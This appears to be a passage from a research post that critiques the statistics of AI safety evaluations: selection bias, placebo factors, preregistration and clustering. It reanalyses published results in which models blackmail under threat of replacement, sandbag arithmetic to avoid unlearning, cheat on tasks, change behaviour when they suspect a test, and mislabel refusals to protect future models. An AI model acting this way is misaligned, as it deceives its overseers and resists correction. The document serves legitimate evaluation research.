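Only a couple of the reasoning tags' effects were clearly different from zero, but the tags can't serve as placebo ablations because their names varied at random during the editing. The eight dates have the same limitation. They had equal shares, so by the formula, comparing any two should show no inflation on average, no matter how strongly the tuning favoured other parts of the text.

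The tags and dates may also affect behaviour. One of the clearer tag effects, though small, came from "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" in the most capable models. Alignment tests often use this tag, and Järviniemi and colleagues see the result as some evidence that models have learned to act differently when it appears. A date can also matter if it looks implausible to a model and leads it to treat the prompt as a possible test.

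The amount of unrelated content is closer to a useful placebo, because changing it alters a lot of text and its two settings were used in unequal shares of runs. The full setting, used in 80% of runs, raised the number of emails to filter from 8 to 16 in one environment and the number of false security alerts from 2 to 6 in another. In the illustration, a factor with this share and no general effect would show an odds ratio of 1.7.

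The results had no consistent direction. With the full content, Anthropic's models failed more often, Meta's failed less often, Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. This makes large inflation across all models less likely. However, the extra emails could have a real effect that hides the inflation, for example by distracting a model from the message that would have triggered the failure.

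An evaluator could create a better placebo by adding a sham factor to a factorial design. For instance, several paragraphs about an office move could match the goal instruction in length and, like it, appear in 89% of the tuning runs. With the illustrative values, the sham factor's log odds ratio would average 0.67 in the tuned environments. The standard error across eleven independent environments would be about 0.28, so even one sham factor would probably reveal an inflation of this size. Adding the factor would require few extra runs, because the same runs measure all the factors.

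### Preregistering the search

Järviniemi and colleagues preregistered their research questions and statistical analysis, publishing the plan before they ran the study, and later listed their departures from it. They dropped three expensive models, changed the baseline for measuring how much the factors explain, and fitted one regression with all twelve factors instead of the two separate regressions they had planned. They report that the changes to the analysis had very little effect on the results.

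Preregistration makes it harder to pick an analysis for its favourable result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study preregistered 29 analysis choices and repeated its main analysis in 18 variations. It found that the choice of scoring method could create or even reverse an apparent safety effect.

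*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers are more tempted to keep searching when they study AI agents than when they study human subjects, because trying another prompt or setting takes almost no time or money.

A plan for the final analysis doesn't correct for choices made while building the environments. In the Institute's study, the researchers were still revising the factors and their settings during the project. A team could also preregister the search before writing the first draft. The plan would state the share of each setting, the number of runs per version, the rule for accepting an edit and the maximum number of versions. The team would still be free to decide the content of each edit, since that can't be known in advance.

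### Interactions and selected scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues' regression assumes that a factor has the same effect whatever the other factors are. Suppose a threat has a log odds ratio of 2 when goals conflict and 0 when they don't. The estimated effect would be roughly 1.5 if goals conflict in 75% of runs, and roughly 1 if they conflict in half. Each estimate is correct for its particular mixture of settings. An even mixture is fairest during tuning, but as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, no mixture is the natural one, because even equal shares depend on which settings the researchers included.

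They ran an exploratory test of whether action efficacy matters more when certain other factors are present, and found nothing significant. They didn't look further, partly because interactions are harder to estimate than main effects. In a separate check, they ran selected configurations 30 times each to see how much of the predictable variation in behaviour their regression captured. It captured about half on average when they added factors specific to each environment, and often much less with only the standard twelve. In one environment, gpt-oss-120b's behaviour depended heavily on which transcripts it was randomly given to review, and none of the twelve factors recorded this.

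*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses a factorial regression to estimate how four prompt features affect a model's factual accuracy and compliance. The regression includes some interactions, which estimate how each effect changes between two versions of the model's overall objective. Each feature is coded as −1 or +1, so the main coefficients describe average effects across both objectives. The confidence intervals account for the tendency of answers to the same question to be similar.

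Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, used far more scenarios. They had three language models write tasks for AI agents, with 1,334 software tools from 28 subject areas to draw on. Each scenario contains a harmless short-term task and a long-term goal that the agent could pursue secretly, such as making sure that it stays in use. The researchers varied four factors:

- whether the agent is given the long-term goal
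- whether it is under pressure, such as a threat of replacement if it fails
- whether it gets no hint, a light hint or a detailed hint about how to pursue the goal
- whether anyone monitors its actions, its actions and reasoning, or neither

A full factorial design would have 36 combinations, but Ruan and colleagues used seven setups, one of which had two kinds of monitoring. Four of the setups cover every combination of goal and pressure without hints, so the effects of those two factors can be separated. The effects of hints and monitoring can be measured only in the combinations that the other setups include.

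Ruan and colleagues selected scenarios instead of repeatedly editing them. They ran four models on each draft with the long-term goal and a light hint present, and kept the draft if at least one model schemed. This left 400 scenarios, from which they made the variants without the goal or the hint. Because every selection run included both the goal and the hint, this corresponds to w = 1 in the formula. Three of the four models used for selection were also among the five they later tested. A fairer filter would have tried each draft in randomly chosen setups, with and without the goal, and on models drawn at random from those in the final test.

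### Ordinary use of AI models

Balanced tuning can make a comparison between two settings fair, but it still raises the failure rate in both. With equal shares and the same illustrative values, picking the best of twelve versions raises the typical failure rate from 2% to about 7.7%. A threat with a true odds ratio of 1.5 then adds 3.4 percentage points to the failure rate in the selected version, but only 1 point in an average one. To estimate how many failures a threat would cause in practice, a company needs the failure rate in ordinary work, which a tuned environment can't provide.

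The odds ratio may also differ in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that their environments are unlike typical situations and may lead models to play a role. In 30% of 6,794 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5, a classifier found that the model believed or suspected it was being tested. Goal conflicts made such suspicions more common in the Claude 4.5 models, so part of the effect of a goal conflict could come from the model reacting to a suspected test. The researchers' data were not strong enough to tell whether suspicion affected the failure rate.

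A model that suspects it is being tested can also fail in a way that has little to do with misbehaviour. In one transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the test and openly refused to take part. The classifier counted this as unsanctioned behaviour because the model hadn't passed on a security alert.

A fair estimate doesn't explain why a factor matters, either. In *methodology for inferring propensities of llms*, a post about the Institute's study, a member of the team writes that most research of this kind shows that alignment training can fail, but not why. They suggest judging such research by how well it predicts models' behaviour in held-out environments. This would also help detect leftover selection bias, provided that the held-out environments were not tuned in the same way. If goal conflicts have much smaller effects there than in the tuned environments, the original estimates were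 probably inflated or specific to the tuned environments.

Failures that nobody tried to produce are another kind of evidence. UK AISI reported a security incident in which AI agents attempting a cyber security challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running with some of its misuse safeguards turned off.

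These failures are much closer to real use than blackmail in a fictional inbox, but the incident doesn't include a comparison between settings that could identify their cause. The Institute also investigated and reported this challenge because agents had misbehaved in it, so 10 in 122 probably overstates how often agents would misbehave in similar challenges.

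## Do published ablation results hold up against these biases?

In the illustrations above, selection alone produced odds ratios of roughly 2 to 5 for factors with no general effect. Some published ablations report much larger effects. Luck in a batch of runs can't produce effects that large, but the choice of environment can still inflate them, and so can choosing the edit that makes the failures disappear.

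### Blackmail

In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, removing both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict eliminated blackmail in all 16 models. Removing only the goal conflict affected the models very differently. These are the rates for six of them, with 100 runs per condition:

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
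| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The drop to zero is far too large to be due to chance. Even if Opus 4's true rate without either factor were 3.7%, the upper end of the Wilson interval for 0 in 100, the odds ratio would be over 600.

This comparison is weak evidence about motives, though, because a model with no threat and no goal at stake has nothing to gain from blackmail. Anthropic also added emails stating very clearly that the model would not be replaced, which may suppress blackmail more than removing the threat alone would.

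Removing only the goal conflict is more informative, since the model still has a reason to act. Anthropic had tuned the scenario against Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.6, and the odds ratio was about 3.9 for both, compared with about 11 for Sonnet 4. If Anthropic did most of its tuning with the goal conflict present, selection should have inflated the effect most for Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.6. Their effects were smaller than those for Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which suggests that selection is not the main cause of the larger effects.

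Short edits that left the threat in place also changed the rate a lot. Three lines of instructions, one of them against using personal affairs as leverage, cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. In another experiment, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment:

| What Opus 4 stated | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
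| It is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Between 0% and 100% |

The overall blackmail rate was therefore between 16% and 30% with the question, compared with at least 86% without it. The question isn't a placebo, because it can make the model suspect a test. But it lowered the odds of blackmail at least 14-fold, while removing the goal conflict lowered them about fourfold.

Anthropic's results also allow a rough estimate of τ, the standard deviation of wording effects, which the illustrations set to 1. In a related scenario, a supposed rival company asks the model for confidential documents. Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight goals, each in conflict with the plans of the company deploying it, and did not threaten to replace it. Opus 4 leaked the documents in 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first and in 84% when its goal was to protect individual autonomy. The log-odds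 of leaking have a standard deviation of about 1.7 across the eight goals, after sampling noise is subtracted. This may overstate the effect of wording, because the goals also differ in content.

If τ = 1.7 and ρ = 0.5, a search through twelve versions would give a factor with no general effect an odds ratio of about 4.0. The goal conflict had almost exactly this effect on Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.6. Selection can't easily explain GPT-4.1's drop from 80% to zero, because the team had not tuned the scenario against that model. Goal conflicts therefore seem to matter in this scenario, but we can't tell from the study how much they matter in general.

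Newer Claude models score near zero on this blackmail scenario, which leaves almost no misbehaviour for an ablation to reduce. Training may have removed the behaviour, or the models may recognise that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed, but that it did so in about 7% of runs when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated.

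### Sandbagging

An ablation compares two arms, one with the factor and one without it, called the *ablated arm*. The blackmail team mainly tuned the arm with the factor. In the sandbagging test, where a model that scores too well in arithmetic faces unlearning, researchers also worked on the ablated arm. *Selection on the ablated arm* means choosing an edit because failures disappeared after it was made.

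Kroiz, Singh and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek R1 had misunderstood what the user wanted. The user wrote that the test would determine whether the model could be deployed, and according to a documentation file, models scoring above 50% would not be deployed. R1 often combined the two and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

The team wrote two edits to remove this confusion. Both deleted the sentence about deployment from the user's message and made the documentation longer. One also added a comment telling models to ignore the section on consequences, which was for developers only. The other moved that section into a changelog, with a note that the developers had removed it from the documentation so that models wouldn't see it, but that the policy still applied.

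R1 scored 50% or lower in 60.5% of runs before the edits, 6.5% with the first edit and 4.2% with the second. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero. R1 was clearly able to do the arithmetic. In a control where low scores led to unlearning instead, it scored 50% or lower in only 5 of 432 runs, as Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues report in a companion post on investigating models' motives.

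Noise is a poor explanation for R1's drop. A model with a true rate of 4.2% would almost never fail in 12 of 20 runs, let alone at a rate near 60% in a larger sample. The team also gives 59.3% as the starting rate but doesn't say whether this comes from a separate batch, so the two starting figures don't count as a replication.

Selection on the ablated arm is a more serious concern. Suppose a team tries J edits on the same version and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate. In the earlier model of wording effects, the edited texts still share part of the original's wording effect, and the rest varies between edits with a standard deviation of τ√(1 − ρ²). Choosing the best edit therefore exaggerates the drop in log-odds by an average of

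e_J τ√(1 − ρ²)

where e_J is the earlier e_K with J edits in place of K versions, or about 1.16 for five edits. With ρ = 0.5, an edit with no systematic effect would seem to reduce the odds of failure by a factor of 2.7 if τ = 1, and 5.5 if τ = 1.7.

R1's drop from 60.5% to 4.2% is an odds ratio of about 35. Dividing by 5.5 to correct for selection leaves about 6, so clarifying the user's intent would still have a substantial effect. The number of edits and the value of ρ are guesses, but selection would have to be much stronger than assumed here to account for the whole drop.

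The result depended heavily on the edit. The simplest clarification added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure the model's maximum mathematical ability, and R1 still sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs with it, an odds ratio of only about 2.8. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues also tried parts of the first edit separately, and these reduced sandbagging less than the full edit did.

They attribute the remaining failures to confusion that the edit hadn't cleared up, because R1 often acknowledged the new sentence in its reasoning and then argued its way around it. But a model that wanted to avoid unlearning might reason in the same way. If researchers treat an edit as a clarification only when the sandbagging disappears, no result could count against the confusion hypothesis. They need to decide from the transcripts whether an edit changed the model's understanding, preferably without knowing how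 often the model failed.

The successful edits may also have weakened the threat. A longer document makes the threat less prominent, and a comment telling models to ignore it gives them a reason to do so. A model that cared about unlearning might therefore sandbag less even if it had never been confused. The team describes the two edits as decorrelated, meaning they work in different ways, but the edits share two of their three changes. A useful placebo would lengthen the documentation by the same amount and leave the confusing sentence in place.

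Such side effects are common. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues write that "you rarely get a counterfactual right on the first try", because the model may interpret an edit in an unexpected way. In one of their tests, a model has to guess a secret number and can cheat by reading the file that contains it. When they presented the task as a casual game instead of an assessment, Kimi K2 Thinking's cheating rate fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the new framing also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating, so the drop may understate the effect of the assessment framing.

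Researchers should look for side effects like this, but they will tend to look harder when an edit fails than when it works. If they then revise only the failed edits, the final comparison will be biased towards their hypothesis.

The effect of an ablation can also depend on which other factors remain. In one test, Kimi K2.5 edited a funding email for a surveillance company and warned the investors in 65% of runs when the company was in Myanmar and 59% when it was in Sweden. After the team removed several other reasons for concern, the same change of country lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The odds ratios are 1.3 and about 7.6, respectively. A team that reports only the combination with the largest drop is again selecting on the ablated arm.

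The team developed the edits on R1 and then applied them to o3 without further changes, so it had less freedom to choose edits for o3. This makes o3 a held-out model, although wording that affects R1 will often affect o3 too.

Researchers disagree about what the o3 result means. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues were less confident about it than about R1 because they couldn't read o3's full reasoning. A researcher from an earlier study of o3's sandbagging objected that one can almost always find some set of edits that makes a misbehaviour disappear. In further data from that study, with 200 runs per condition, when a high score led to consequences such as unlearning, o3 still sandbagged under many prompts that left out the confusing sentence. It did not do so with the control consequences. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues accepted that these data answered their main objection and that they had worded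 their conclusion about o3 too strongly.

Confusion is a good explanation for much of R1's sandbagging in this environment, as both the edits and the model's reasoning support it. The same edits don't rule out that o3 was partly trying to avoid the consequences.

### Mislabelled transcripts

In their labelling experiment, Lynch and colleagues compared prompts that were almost identical, so neither arm left much room for selection. The correct label for each refusal was "non-compliant", and the standard prompt warned that the developer would use non-compliant transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models. The reversed prompt gave the same warning about compliant ones, and a third prompt mentioned no consequence. The table gives the share of wrong labels:

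| Judge | Standard | No stated consequence | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 3.3% |

Between the standard and reversed prompts, the odds ratio is about 30 for Mythos Preview and 84 for Opus 4.8.

Each percentage comes from 90 labels, but there were only 18 transcripts, or five labels per transcript if the team divided them evenly. A judge that mislabels a transcript once will probably mislabel it again, so five labels of one transcript contain less information than single labels of five transcripts. Statisticians call this *clustering*. If r is the correlation between two labels of the same transcript, the effective sample size is about

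90 / (1 + 4r)

The effective sample size is 30 when r = 0.5 and 18 when r = 1. Lynch and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual labels, which treats all 90 as independent. For Mythos Preview with the standard prompt, a Wilson interval runs from 77% to 91% with 90 independent labels and from 63% to 95% with an effective sample of 18. With the reversed prompt, the interval for an effective sample of 18 runs from 6% to 39%, so there is a clear gap between the two prompts' intervals even under complete clustering (r = 1).

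The totals also show that the difference cannot come from only a few transcripts. Mythos Preview gave 77 wrong labels with the standard prompt and 15 with the reversed one, a difference of 62. If each transcript received five labels per prompt, it can account for at most five of the 62, so the judge must have made fewer errors with the reversed prompt on at least 13 of the 18 transcripts and more errors on at most four. The least favourable split, 14 against 4, gives p ≈ 0.03 in a sign test, which uses only the direction of each transcript's change. The same limits apply to Opus 4.8, whose totals differ by 64.

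A better analysis would resample whole transcripts, keeping all the labels for each one under both prompts. This preserves the pairing between prompts, so differences in transcript difficulty would largely cancel out.

Resampling can't make up for a narrow choice of transcripts. Ten are about experiments meant to distress AI systems, eight are about mass surveillance, and the model that refuses is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 18. As evidence about Claude models' values in general, they are closer to two independent cases than to 18. The Institute's study has a similar weakness, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that the chip-purchase environment accounted for much of their goal-conflict result.

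Choosing transcripts about values that Claude models often defend probably raised the standard error rate, and the warning may have a smaller effect on transcripts about other topics. But this choice can't explain why the same judges changed their labels on the same transcripts. The two prompts differ only in which label the warning mentions, so ρ should be close to 1, and wording should inflate the estimate very little.

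Another experiment roughly shows how much a one-line edit can change the results. In the prompt with no stated consequence, the team deleted the line that described the judge as a classifier in a training pipeline. Wrong labels fell by about 3 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 and by 17 for Opus 4.7, but rose by 12 for Sonnet 4.6. This isn't a true placebo, since the line hints at how the developer will use the labels. Reversing the consequence had a much larger effect, about 70 points for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

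After seeing results, the team raised Opus 4.8's output limit because the model often reached it before giving a label. The standard error rate then rose from 50.0% to 74.4%. The change was reasonable, and even the original 50.0% is far above the 3.3% with the reversed prompt.

The error rate itself depends much more on the wording. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's errors with the standard warning from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a valid label. Clustering also matters more when errors are rare. When judges could decline to label, Opus 4.8 still gave a wrong label in 16.7% of cases with the standard warning, but in at most 3.3% with the reversed warning. The difference is about 12 labels, which could come from as few as three transcripts.

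A second setting gave similar results. The team asked auditor models to run a whole simulated deployment and then label the result, with ten runs per model and condition. With the standard warning, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. With the reversed warning, none of the 30 labels was wrong. These results support the claim that stated consequences can change how Claude models label refusals like these, but they don't give an error rate for real training pipelines.

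### Leaking from a laboratory

The scenario about leaking safety results has no ablation, but its follow-up looks like a failed replication. Claude Opus 4.5 coached an employee towards disclosure in the case study, but disclosed nothing itself in 20 later runs. The revised script, the narrower definition of failure and luck in the original transcript could each explain the difference.

Chance alone could explain why a behaviour found in exploratory transcripts is absent from fresh runs. Suppose Opus 4.5 coached an employee in 5% of runs. A team that read 40 exploratory transcripts would have an 87% chance of finding at least one example, and 20 fresh runs would have a 36% chance of containing none. The 40 is only an illustration, but any search for striking transcripts will find some rare behaviours.

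However, the 0 in 20 result doesn't show that coaching is rare, because coaching wasn't counted. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to score coaching, which consists of many messages that each look reasonable. The revised script, with its less active employee, may also have made disclosure less likely.

The team could separate these explanations by rerunning the old and new scripts and scoring every transcript under both definitions. Comparing the scripts under one definition would show the effect of the revision, and comparing the definitions on the same transcripts would show the effect of the narrower outcome. A low coaching rate in fresh runs of the old script would suggest that luck contributed to the original discovery. The new script's transcripts are already public, so human readers could score them for coaching without any further runs.

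Luck could also explain the differences between models in this scenario. Opus 4.7 disclosed information in 3 of 20 runs, six models did so once and six never did, for a total of 9 disclosures in 260 runs. If all 13 models had the same true rate of 3.5%, about six would be expected to have none, and the chance of at least one model having three or more would be roughly one in three. The team also focused more of its later tuning on Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Opus 4.7's higher count is weak evidence that it leaks more than the others.

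### Comparing the four results

| Result | Selection on noise | Selection on versions | Selection on the ablated arm | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Negligible | Likely, because Anthropic tuned the story until Claude models blackmailed | Possible, because the version without a threat also promised that the model was safe | Models can resort to blackmail, and in this story they need a threat or a goal conflict to do so |
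| Sandbagging | Negligible | Likely, because the team picked an environment and a model with a high failure rate | Likely, because weaker clarifications left much more sandbagging | Confusion explains much of R1's sandbagging in this environment, but perhaps not all of o3's |
| Mislabelling | Small, even with complete clustering | Likely for the error rates, but small for the effect of reversing the consequence | Small, because the prompts differ only in which label the warning mentions | Stated consequences change how Claude models label refusals on these topics |
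| Lab leaking | Possible, but mixed up with changes to the script and the outcome | Likely, because disclosure rates depended on the script | None, because there was no ablation | Opus 4.5 can coach an employee towards disclosure, at an unknown rate |
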